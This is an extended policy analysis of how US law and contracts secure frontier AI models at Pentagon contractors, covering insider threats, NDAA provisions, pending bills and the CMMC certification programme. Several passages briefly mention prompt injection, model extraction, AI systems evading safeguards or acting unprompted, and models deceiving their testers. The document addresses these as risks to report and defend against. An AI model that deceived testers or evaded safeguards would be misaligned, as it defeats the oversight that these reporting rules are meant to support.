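People who consider foreign staff a serious risk can point to Linwei Ding, who took Google's files while setting up a company in China. Their concern about pressure is also reasonable, because Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, and an honest engineer may give in when officials visit a parent. Good vetting at hiring would not reveal this, and Anthropic has warned investors that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. *Spies are targeting US AI labs,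 experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology. Senator Banks cited Chinese nationals at AI companies when he told Fox why contractors should have to report possible insider threats.

The OpenAI case has strengthened this view, perhaps more than it should. Prosecutors say that Alfozan communicated with a Saudi royal, and agents arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia (ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026)). But they have not charged him with espionage, and as of mid-October the government had not said whether he was acting for anyone else, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech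 Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues reported in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (2026) that he had a green card, a background at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Meta, and more than ten years in the country. Because of his green card, export rules would have treated him like a citizen. A rule requiring all staff to be citizens would have kept him out, but a rule covering only the people who handle model weights might not have applied to him.

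Some of the other evidence is weaker. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) supports the fear of Chinese employees by citing a hacker who stole details of OpenAI's technology from its messaging system in 2023, but a break-in from outside is not evidence about employees.

Opponents of exclusion argue that it would send valuable people to competitors. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in their sample who worked in the United States in 2019, and found that six years later 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. The United States therefore kept most of the benefit of their work, though staying does not prove that someone is not a spy. One researcher who left, Yang Zhilin, studied for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot, which makes the Kimi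 models. A company that dismissed its Chinese researchers could expect some of them to move to China too, taking their knowledge of its training methods with them.

In 1950 the US government withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist in California, on suspicion of communist sympathies. Five years later it let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Suspicion has also fallen on innocent people more recently. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed, and that in a 2021 survey 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt the US government had racially profiled them. Companies often learn of recruitment attempts because employees report being approached by a stranger, and frightened employees are less likely to do so.

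The two sides disagree mainly about how well nationality predicts risk once a company has controlled access properly. Nationality is relevant because some governments have more power over their citizens than others. But Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies in American history, were US-born citizens with clearances. A ban on foreigners would exclude many harmless and productive people without reducing the danger from citizens. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue instead for vetting based on risk, which they think would let American companies keep recruiting the world's best researchers. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan has gone further and called for a faster route to citizenship for foreign AI staff. This would also allow more of the people who understand the models to apply for clearances.

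### Staff who want to report safety problems

Monitoring that catches spies can also catch whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks the company has hidden a dangerous test result may search other teams' documents, save copies and write to someone outside the company. Network monitoring software would flag this as possible theft. The company may then mistake the engineer for a spy, or a manager may use the suspicion as a pretext for acting against the engineer.

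If the company reports an employee with a clearance to the government under the 13 guidelines, officials may suspend the clearance, and the employee may lose the job long before anyone decides whether the report was fair. An article in the National Law Review warned contractors that they would need a policy for false or malicious reports and would have to decide what protection to promise whistleblowers. For a foreign employee without a clearance, dismissal can also end the right to stay in the country.

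Contractors' employees can lawfully report security failings "without fear of reprisal" on hotlines run by federal agencies. Under the NISPOM text on eCFR, companies must tell all personnel that they may use these hotlines for matters of national security significance. Federal law also forbids defence contractors to punish employees for reporting gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, to certain people, including inspectors general and members of Congress. Separate rules cover work for the intelligence agencies. But the hotlines are for security problems, and a researcher's worry that next year's model may deceive its testers is hard to present as a specific danger. If the evidence is classified, the researcher cannot show it to a journalist, an outside scientist or most regulators.

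Secrecy can also keep people from discovering problems. When a company restricts its newest model to a closed group, fewer safety researchers see the test results, and those who do have fewer colleagues to check a suspicion with. The company can reduce the damage by putting safety staff inside each closed group and letting them complain to a cleared person outside the management chain. Its insider-threat team should not be able to read those complaints, and someone independent should review any action against an employee who recently complained.

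## Security rules written specially for AI contractors

Clearances and insider-threat programmes do not cover most of the people who can copy or alter a commercial model, nor do the cybersecurity clauses cover most of the machines those people use. Since December 2025, Congress and the White House have produced measures aimed specifically at AI. Some are law, others are only bills, and several are voluntary for developers. This section compares the measures by applying each one to the same theft.

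A developer might have a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and serve its model to the Army from an approved cloud region. An intruder with an engineer's stolen login then spends two weeks copying that model's weights from the company's training cluster, which holds no Army files. When the company discovers the theft, the existing DFARS clause generally does not require it to tell the Pentagon. The Army would still have good reasons to want to know. Anyone who has the weights can run the model in private, try millions of inputs until some make it fail, and then use those inputs against soldiers. An intruder who could read the files may also have been able to change them.

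### Section 1513: a framework that covers the weights

The measure with the widest reach, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and then to make contractors follow it.

The framework protects any AI system the Pentagon acquires, along with "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. Congress lists model weights, source code, training data, details of the methods and algorithms, and software for testing whether the system is trustworthy. This coverage goes well beyond the rules for CUI and classified information.

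The rules cover companies that develop, deploy, store or host such a system under "a contract or other agreement". "Other agreement" includes "other transaction" deals like OpenAI's 2025 award. A data-centre company that only stores the weights under its own Pentagon contract would also be covered.

The framework must address counterfeit parts and poisoned data in the supply chain, deliberate tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of models and data. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The insider provision covers risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense" but does not mention the developer's engineers, who have far more access to the weights. The list is not exhaustive, so the Pentagon could add contractors' staff.

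Contractors must protect systems in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, with priority for the most capable systems. At the highest level, the protection must be similar to that of "national security systems", the government's computers for intelligence, weapons, military command and classified data. That standard would be demanding for a commercial training cluster. It does not match any one level on RAND's scale, so officials would have to work out which controls a cluster would need to meet it.

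A developer has no duty under Section 1513 until the Pentagon amends the DFARS or takes "other similar action". Congress told the Pentagon to build on existing standards as far as feasible, including NIST's SP 800 series and CMMC, the certification programme whose second phase the Pentagon has since suspended. Reusing these standards would save contractors from learning a completely new system, but CMMC, which starts from the systems that hold government information, would have to start instead from those that store or can change model weights.

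### Weighing security against speed

Before the Pentagon imposes security rules on AI contractors, Congress requires it to consider the costs and benefits to the department itself, to national security and to American technological leadership. In particular, it must weigh the harm from slowing AI development against the risks that the rules would reduce. It must also tailor each rule to what a company does, so a firm that hosts a finished model might have different duties from the one that trained it.

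The department is supposed to compare competing requirements openly. For instance, it could protect weights by disconnecting a training cluster from outside networks or by using hardware to limit how much data can leave. Disconnection would keep out more attacks. The data limit would interfere less with research and still make it much harder to steal terabytes in two weeks, but it would do almost nothing against sabotage. Officials might therefore choose differently depending on whether they consider sabotage as well as theft.

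Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, doubt that the Pentagon will give security enough weight. They cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not settle the question, because the second remark is about alignment, and a well-aligned model is just as easy to steal as a misaligned one. Still, the law lets the same department decide how to weigh security against speed, and Congress set no minimum level of security that it must keep.

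It is also unclear which models the framework covers, because it applies to systems the Pentagon "acquired". A developer might argue that a customer who pays for answers over a network has acquired a service and not the model behind it, though Congress probably did not intend to exclude the most common way of selling AI. Unreleased models are harder to include, because the Pentagon has not acquired a company's best model if the company keeps it for its own research. That model might count as a component if it wrote code or training data for a later military model, but by then someone could already have stolen it.

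### Deadlines that have passed

A neighbouring provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), deals with the Pentagon's own security practices. It gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put into effect a security policy for the AI it uses. The policy must address several attacks that older cybersecurity rules were not written for:

- malicious code hidden in the file that stores a model, which runs when someone loads it
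- instructions planted in material that a model reads, known as prompt injection
- "model extraction", which includes distillation

The Pentagon also had to review its practices and report to the armed services committees by 31 August. Congress asked it to identify gaps, assess the risk from AI software that staff use without permission, and name any further legal powers it needs. None of this directly binds developers, although the Pentagon could apply parts of the policy to them through its contracts.

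Section 1513 required an update to the same committees, also by 16 June. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish what it produces, so a missed deadline could easily escape public notice. Basumallik and colleagues ran into this problem with another part of the law, which gave the Pentagon until 1 April to set up a committee of senior officials to prepare for more advanced AI. At the end of June, public material did not show whether it had done so.

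Neither the framework for contractors nor the contract clause that would enforce it has a deadline. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 NDAA and took years to come into effect. The Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025. At that pace, an AI clause would start to bind contractors in late 2031, when the model in the example would be long out of date. The Pentagon could move faster this time because it can reuse much of CMMC, but the expanded foreign-ownership checks from the same 2020 law have been even slower.

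Another provision, Section 1533, does set deadlines. A team of Pentagon technology officials must finish a standard way of assessing AI models, including their security, by June 2027, and must assess the department's major systems by January 2028. Systems don't count as major if they have fewer than 500 users a year or are still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's software, for example, could easily be one of them.

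Congress acted more directly to keep products out. Listing forbidden suppliers is much easier than specifying how a permitted one should guard its training cluster. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a ban in the same law on the Pentagon's use of AI from DeepSeek and from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism.

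### NSPM-11: help for willing companies

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, relies mainly on cooperation to protect developers' models. Its security partnerships are for "willing" companies, so the developer in the example could have declined to join. If it had joined, it might have received warnings about the group that attacked it, because the partnerships include sharing threat intelligence. The agencies had until 3 October to set up the partnerships.

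According to Ward & Berry, the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with any company that shows a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. The requirement extends to subcontractors, and waivers are narrow and temporary. Ward & Berry advise contractors to treat the provisions on censorship, bias and surveillance as "live termination risks". A single theft would not amount to a repeated pattern, so the developer would probably keep its contract.

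If the developer feared that the intruder had altered the model, it might want to switch off or replace the Army's version that afternoon. NSPM-11 forbids disabling or changing a national security system without federal approval. This rule prevents a supplier from cutting off soldiers in a dispute, but it could also delay an emergency repair. If the Army's service counts as such a system, the contract should name an official who can approve urgent changes at any hour.

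More binding terms may come from a governance policy for AI in national security systems, which Ward & Berry expect to create compliance duties. Officials had 90 days to issue the policy and a classified addendum. Most of a developer's engineers would not be allowed to read the addendum, even if it affected how they should protect the model weights. The company would need cleared staff to turn it into instructions for everyone else.

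An executive order from three days earlier created another voluntary arrangement, under which developers of the most capable models may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The government must provide cybersecurity and guard against insider risks on its side. Early access might help officials find a dangerous flaw, but it also increases the number of people who can use a model before its release.

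Ward & Berry see a conflict between the two documents, because the order aims to lock down the best models while the memorandum pushes agencies to adopt AI quickly from many suppliers, including open-source ones. The conflict is smaller for openly published weights, since there is no point in protecting them from theft. Agencies would still need to check that the copy they install is the one its makers published.

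### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

The senators' October 2026 proposal, named in the Vincent article as the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for large AI contractors. Unlike Section 1513, it specifies much of what the companies would have to report.

A covered company would describe its security measures and tell the Pentagon who has access to its model weights and training. It would also disclose suspected incidents, including unauthorised access, theft, sabotage, and AI behaviour such as evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. At least every 90 days, the company would certify that the information was still accurate and complete.

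The company would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights. It would have seven days to report a material vulnerability in a model, or worrying conduct, starting when it discovers that the issue is material. The second deadline is easier to stretch. If engineers found a fault that let any researcher open the weight files, and the company took three weeks to decide that the fault was material, it could report four weeks after finding it and still be on time.

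The rules would also need to define how the $100 million threshold is measured. If they counted a contract's maximum value, all four of the Pentagon's 2025 awards to AI developers would have passed it immediately. If they counted only money actually committed, a company could work on sensitive systems for years before having to report anything.

Banks said the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". The added visibility would be valuable, since officials now depend largely on what developers choose to tell them. But the reporting duties would not require good security, and the bill's security guidance would be voluntary. A company could comply fully by truthfully reporting that 800 people can copy its weights. The Pentagon would then have to demand changes in the next contract or buy from someone else.

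A central record of who can access the weights would also help a foreign intelligence service that stole it find people to bribe or threaten. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by collecting only job roles and headcounts, and inspecting the names at the company when it had a reason to.

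Gillibrand had introduced a related bill, *S. 4656* (2026), in June. It would also require contractors to report some AI incidents within 72 hours and others within seven days, under both existing and new AI development contracts. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, contractors would have to state in each report whether anyone had accessed or altered model weights or data, and what they had done to contain the problem. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Asking about alteration is particularly useful to a military customer, because a company dealing with a theft may otherwise concentrate on what was stolen.

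### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas took a softer approach to the same problem. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June to the House version of the 2027 NDAA, would have the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats and espionage at AI contractors. The guidance would identify the jobs, models and systems that need extra protection, and cover vetting, access controls, monitoring and the detection of unusual behaviour.

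The amendment states that it does not require contractors to adopt any of these measures. But it covers more companies than the Banks–Gillibrand bill because it sets no minimum contract value. A small firm that maintains a model for the Pentagon and has access to its weights would receive the same guidance as OpenAI.

The timetable is awkward because the Pentagon's first guidance would be due 180 days after the law passed, while its assessment of the risks could take a year. It would therefore publish advice first and revise it after completing the assessment. Jackson's text requires a report to Congress by 1 July 2028, including any recommendation for further powers.

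There is a reasonable case for starting with advice. RAND's experts disagreed about how to protect weights from the most capable states, and a mandatory rule could lock in measures that slow research without stopping a serious attacker. If a voluntary measure fails, a developer can also drop it without asking a contracting officer. But some protections are well understood. Few specialists would defend letting hundreds of people copy the weights without a second person's approval. If such basic protections are only advice, the companies that most need them can save money by ignoring them, and the companies most likely to adopt them are those that already take security seriously.

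The National Security Agency (NSA) may be better placed than the Pentagon's procurement staff to give security advice, because it knows about attacks that have never become public. FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill* describes the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly, which has a companion bill in the House. The NSA's AI Security Center would write a "playbook" on defending advanced AI against foreign states. It would cover protecting weights, insider threats and the parts of the supply chain whose loss would most help a rival build its own system. The agency would interview experts, talk to leading developers and visit their facilities.

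Section 6601 of the 2026 NDAA similarly directs the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service. Developers don't have to follow the guidance. But the Pentagon could use it to fill in the framework under Section 1513, which would turn the NSA's advice into contract terms without another act of Congress.

### Reporting what an AI system does

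Some proposals for the 2027 NDAA focus on failures of the AI itself. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a central Pentagon programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), incidents would include cases where an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse. A vulnerability would be a weakness that could affect a mission, compromise the system's integrity, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised behaviour.

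These definitions fit a model that starts giving soldiers bad answers better than they fit a stolen one. In the example, the model would still work normally for the Army after being copied, so the theft might not count as an incident. The weakness that let the intruder in could count as a vulnerability if it also let them change the model. But the draft did not make clear who would have to report.

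The draft is more helpful to employees who notice a problem. Military personnel, civilian officials and the staff of contractors and subcontractors could make protected disclosures, with procedures for handling secret and commercially sensitive material. This might give an engineer at an AI company a lawful place to take evidence that a model had deceived its testers. The protection is limited, however. Wiley's lawyers point out that a good-faith report could not lead to adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". An agency could still act on the fault that the report revealed, so management might discourage staff from using the channel. The lawyers also expect that broad reporting could make developers more hesitant to show unfinished models to the government.

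In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a central repository for incident reports as part of a law on autonomous weapons and military AI. Its version of the NDAA would also have the Pentagon develop security standards for AI agents and help small businesses pay for CMMC certification. Standards for agents would fill a gap in the current requirements, which NIST wrote mainly for human users and ordinary software. An agent that can read files, run programs and send messages can do as much damage as a careless administrator, and it is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

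### What reached the final 2027 bill

Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version of the NDAA by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, eight days after a vote to begin debate in the Senate had failed. Banks wanted the reporting duties he proposed to be included in the same law, and Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* describes them as part of the NDAA.

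A new version of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on 8 December with provision for a joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators explain their compromise. It includes at least one AI security measure, a pilot programme in Section 234 for "automated data security posture management" on AI systems. Tools for this search an organisation's systems for sensitive data and flag places where too many people can reach it. They might have shown the developer in the example that one engineer's login opened more of the cluster than it should have. A pilot programme tests whether such tools work, but does not require every AI contractor to use them.

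It is less certain whether the contractor reporting duties and the incident programme became law. Neither a senator's description of NDAA language nor a committee's approval in June shows that a measure survived the December negotiations, and the bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

### The same theft under each measure

The table applies each measure to the theft from the training cluster. It assumes that Congress has passed the bills and proposals in the form described above and that any implementing rules are in force.

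| Measure | Whom it covers | Binding on the developer? | After the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 (law) | The Pentagon and the AI it uses | No | The developer owes nothing under this section |
| Section 1513 (law) | Companies with a Pentagon agreement to develop, deploy, store or host AI | Only once the Pentagon writes a clause | Depends on the clause, but the framework must include procedures for reporting incidents |
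| NSPM-11 partnerships (presidential memorandum) | Willing companies | No | A partner could ask the agencies for help |
| Section 6601 (law) | The NSA, which must write guidance | No | The developer could follow the NSA's advice |
| Banks–Gillibrand (bill) | AI contractors with deals of $100 million or more | Yes | Report within 72 hours, then certify up-to-date information at least every 90 days |
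| S. 4656 (bill) | Contractors with new or existing AI development contracts | Yes | Report within 72 hours or seven days, saying whether anyone accessed or altered the weights |
| Jackson amendment (proposal) | Contractors that develop, maintain or operate AI for the Pentagon and have access to it | No | The developer could follow the Pentagon's advice |
| House incident programme (proposal) | Pentagon and contractor personnel | Unclear | Staff could report the weakness and receive some protection |

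The Banks–Gillibrand bill would require the first report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Three days is seldom enough to reconstruct what an intruder did over two weeks, so the report would probably be incomplete. Even so, it would allow the Army to stop accepting updates and compare its copy of the model with one from before the break-in. Without a report, the Army might install a new version from the compromised company on Tuesday.

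Reporting comes too late to prevent the loss. Of these measures, only Section 1513 would lead to mandatory protections that could have stopped the intruder, such as a limit on outgoing data or a second person's approval to open the weights. To stop the intruder, the Pentagon would have to choose those controls and apply them to the training cluster as well as the Army's cloud region.

The result changes if the developer sells its model only through a cloud company and has no agreement with the Pentagon. Section 1513 covers only companies that have their own agreement with the department, so it would cover the cloud company but not the developer, even though the weights were stolen from the developer's cluster. The Pentagon could require the cloud company to pass the duties down to the developer, as the DFARS clause already requires contractors to do with subcontractors. Otherwise, a developer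 could avoid the new rules by supplying its model to the military through another company.

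## How compliance is checked and punished

A clause that limits how much data can leave a training cluster is of little use unless someone checks that the limit is in place. The Pentagon checks compliance with its current cybersecurity requirements through self-assessment by the company, inspection by a licensed private firm, or inspection by the government. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme determines which of these a contract requires. It adds few security requirements of its own and mainly checks whether contractors meet the ones they have already accepted.

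### Levels and phases

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a March audit for Congress, describes three security levels. The Pentagon office that needs the work chooses the level based on how sensitive the information is, and a bidder must have reached that level by the time of the award.

| Level | Information the company handles | What it must meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | The 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year |
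| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | The company or, for defence-related CUI, a licensed private firm, every three years |
| 3 | CUI for critical programmes | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | Government inspectors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

A company that assesses itself works through a checklist, often using the same staff who did the security work, and enters the result in a Pentagon database. The 110 requirements break down into 320 points to check, according to *Where CMMC stands right now* (2026), a news tracker from Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

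Private assessors read the company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures. They must work for a firm authorised by The Cyber AB, a private body that runs the assessment system under a Pentagon contract. The firm must first pass a government inspection of its own computers. The company being assessed chooses and pays the firm, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient, although it could lose its authorisation for being too lenient.

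The government inspectors work for the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, part of the agency that manages the Pentagon's contracts. They carry out Level 3 assessments and occasionally check other contractors.

For the developer that serves the Army's logistics office, a CMMC assessor would visit the enclave where engineers test the model on Army files, and look at the login and monitoring tools that guard it. The approved cloud region goes through the separate process for cloud services, and nobody would inspect the training cluster.

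The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, Phase II would have required many companies with CUI to pass an outside assessment before they could compete for covered contracts. Level 3 inspections would have started a year later, and by November 2028 the programme would have applied to all covered contracts.

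### Working out a score

A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points. The assessor subtracts five, three or one points for each requirement the company fails to meet, depending on how much the failure endangers controlled unclassified information.

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Staff log in with only a password | 5 |
| The system runs any program that an engineer installs | 5 |
| Nobody scans for known software flaws | 5 |
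| Nobody monitors network traffic for attacks | 5 |
| Ten AI agents share one account, so the logs cannot show who started each one | 3 |
| Screens do not lock when idle | 1 |

The developer meets 104 of the 110 requirements, or about 95%, but it loses 24 points for the six it misses and scores 86. The scale goes down to −203, so a company that met almost none of the requirements would score well below zero.

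A full pass requires a score of 110. A company needs at least 88 to post a Level 2 self-assessment with "conditional" status, according to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, and it then has 180 days to close the remaining gaps. In general, though, it may postpone only one-point requirements, so if the developer fixed everything except the password-only logins, it would score 105 and still fail. If it had no written security plan for the enclave, it would get no score.

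This weighting makes sense for protecting documents, but a developer can score 110 while any of its researchers can copy the weights.

### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme and all later milestones. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, wrote that the programme was "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers quickly (Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). Contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from current invitations to bid and existing contracts (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026). The 110 security requirements, the 72-hour reporting rule and self-assessment stayed in force, and the government kept the right to make spot checks.

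A new CMMC Reform Task Force had 60 days to review the programme. It received more than 1,100 industry responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. Harper reported Davies' assurance that people, not AI, were reading them. She said more than half of respondents supported the pause and some reform.

The review period ended on 11 September, but by mid-November the Pentagon had still not published the task force's report. Outsiders know of its findings only from internal documents that Federal News Network obtained in October. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems, says the documents covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defence companies. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information they had to protect, and some complained about assessors' fees.

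Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes the task force's proposals as short- and medium-term steps. They include better marking of CUI, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for companies' work under other security standards, and a move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171. Secureframe reported that one option would restart Phase II within about 90 days for a smaller group of contractors. The Pentagon had not adopted any of these proposals.

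### Whether the pause was right

Cost is the most common argument for the pause. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, including its own staff's time. The Small Business Administration put the total at up to $594,000. CSIS points out that the larger figure is high mainly because many companies would first have to fix their security, which their contracts have required since 2017. The pause saves a company the cost of an outside assessment, but the company is still legally required to pay for multifactor login. Most of the complaints in the leaked documents are about expenses that continue despite the pause, which is consistent with CSIS's point.

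Assessors are in short supply. At the end of 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead an assessment. GAO puts the number of defence contractors at about 200,000. If a third of them needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 240 a year, or nearly one every working day. Another 28 firms were waiting for an inspection or authorisation. If all of them were authorised, each firm would still have to complete about 185 a year. Pentagon officials told GAO they could waive the requirement where necessary. GAO replied that too many waivers would defeat the purpose of the programme.

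Davies also objects to one-off checks. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, because an assessment describes a company on a particular day while attackers keep changing their methods. This is a particular problem for AI developers, because a certificate lasts three years, and in that time a developer might release a dozen models and replace most of the machines it trained them on. But a self-assessment is also a one-off check, so the pause doesn't by itself make checks more frequent.

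Katie Arrington, who led the creation of CMMC and later performed the duties of Pentagon chief information officer, argues against loosening the standard. In her Defense One article *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, she writes that she built the programme because contractors could simply promise they were secure, and that "unverified promises are not a security strategy". She thinks attackers have become faster and better funded since then.

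Arrington accepts that the programme's checks are poorly matched to the sensitivity of the information companies hold. Two subcontractors doing nearly identical work can face completely different assessments, because people manually decide which information counts as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Some small firms pay for heavy checks they don't need, while others with sensitive files get light ones. She would use AI to read contracts and flag likely CUI, with an official making the decision. She would also offer small companies government-backed loans for security.

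Arrington and Davies both want the heaviest checks to fall on fewer companies, but they differ over what should happen in the meantime. The Pentagon has gone back to relying mostly on contractors to vouch for their own compliance, the arrangement Arrington set out to replace. Restarting checks for companies with the most sensitive work would have met most of the objections to Phase II without leaving those companies unchecked for months.

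### What happens to the AI rules

Section 1513, the law on security for AI contractors, requires the Pentagon to build on existing standards such as CMMC as far as feasible. The suspension does not change that law, but it leaves the Pentagon with little to build on. If officials added AI requirements to CMMC under the current instructions, contracting officers would have to accept a developer's own assessment of its security. In the earlier example, the developer would have reported that its cluster was secure before an intruder stole its weights, and contracting officers would have had to accept that report.

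The Pentagon could wait for the reformed programme or write a separate AI clause with its own inspections. The separate clause seems better for the largest developers, because the main reasons for the pause barely apply to them. There are only a handful of them, so a shortage of assessors for 200,000 contractors is irrelevant, and a company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford an inspection. A small firm that labels data for one of these developers would need something cheaper, like any other small contractor.

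The new programme would suit AI developers much better than the one the Pentagon suspended if it followed Davies' ideas about continuous checks and production lines, and counted training clusters as production lines.

### What a company can lose

The simplest penalty is that a bidder without the required CMMC level cannot win the contract, even if its product is the best. After the award, a contracting officer can withhold progress payments, decline to extend the contract or terminate it. In 2022 the Pentagon reminded contracting officers that failing to have or make progress on a plan for meeting SP 800-171 could be a material breach of contract.

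For more serious misconduct, officials can bar a company from new contracts with any federal agency, usually for up to three years. This "debarment" requires evidence that the company is not a responsible supplier, and is separate from the supply-chain-risk designation that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. Debarring a company that provides one of the few models on a classified network would also hurt the military, so the threat is less credible against a leading developer than against one of many machine shops.

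The False Claims Act provides the penalty that contractors' lawyers discuss most. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs the annual affirmation without asking whether it is accurate can make the company liable. The risk of a breach is enough for liability, even if no breach has occurred, according to Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

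Private individuals can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. That gives employees a strong reason to come forward, and they are often the only people who know that a company's score is wrong. Ramish and Prince think the pause may increase the risk of such cases, because the government now relies more heavily on what companies say about themselves.

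### Four settlements

MORSE, an aerospace engineering company in Massachusetts, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million. SecurityWeek reported that a whistleblower accused it of inflating its score, having no consolidated security plan and using an email service that did not meet government requirements. The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the right score was −142, but MORSE did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

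In May 2025 Raytheon, its parent RTX and Nightwing, which had bought one of Raytheon's cybersecurity businesses, agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations involving 29 contracts and subcontracts from 2015 to 2021. The government alleged that Raytheon had done military work on an internal development system that lacked the required protections and had no security plan. Alston & Bird notes that about 18% of the settlement went to the whistleblower, a former director of engineering. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake if an engineer moved Army files from the secure enclave to a more convenient research machine.

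The case against Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, is the most interesting one for AI companies because it concerned a product. The government alleged that Illumina sold federal agencies sequencing systems whose software had security weaknesses, while claiming that the software met cybersecurity standards. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* describes the $9.8 million settlement. A developer that assured the Pentagon, without checking, that nobody could have tampered with its model might face a similar claim even if its enclave met every security requirement.

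The largest of the four settlements came in November 2026, when ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million. The government alleged that they had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements on contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA from 2018 to 2024. Their former director of cybersecurity brought the case and will receive $2.35 million, according to Secureframe.

Smaller companies have settled for less. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 in June 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). These agreements resolve allegations without a trial, so they are better evidence of what prosecutors are willing to pursue than of what a court would punish.

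The sums would be small for a frontier developer, because damages depend on the government's loss, which is unlikely to exceed what it paid. The Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI's 2025 award, so triple damages on that amount would be about $6 million, before the penalties for individual claims. The theft of a leading model could do far more harm. The law also punishes dishonesty rather than weak security, so a developer that openly admitted its poor security would owe nothing under it.

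### Whether checks make companies safer

There is strong evidence that contractors overrate their own security. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that companies did not consistently protect controlled unclassified information (CUI) as their contracts required. CSIS reports that a 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation. The sample is small, and the inspectors may have chosen contractors they were worried about, but bad luck is unlikely to explain violations at all ten. MORSE overstated its score by 246 points on a 313-point scale.

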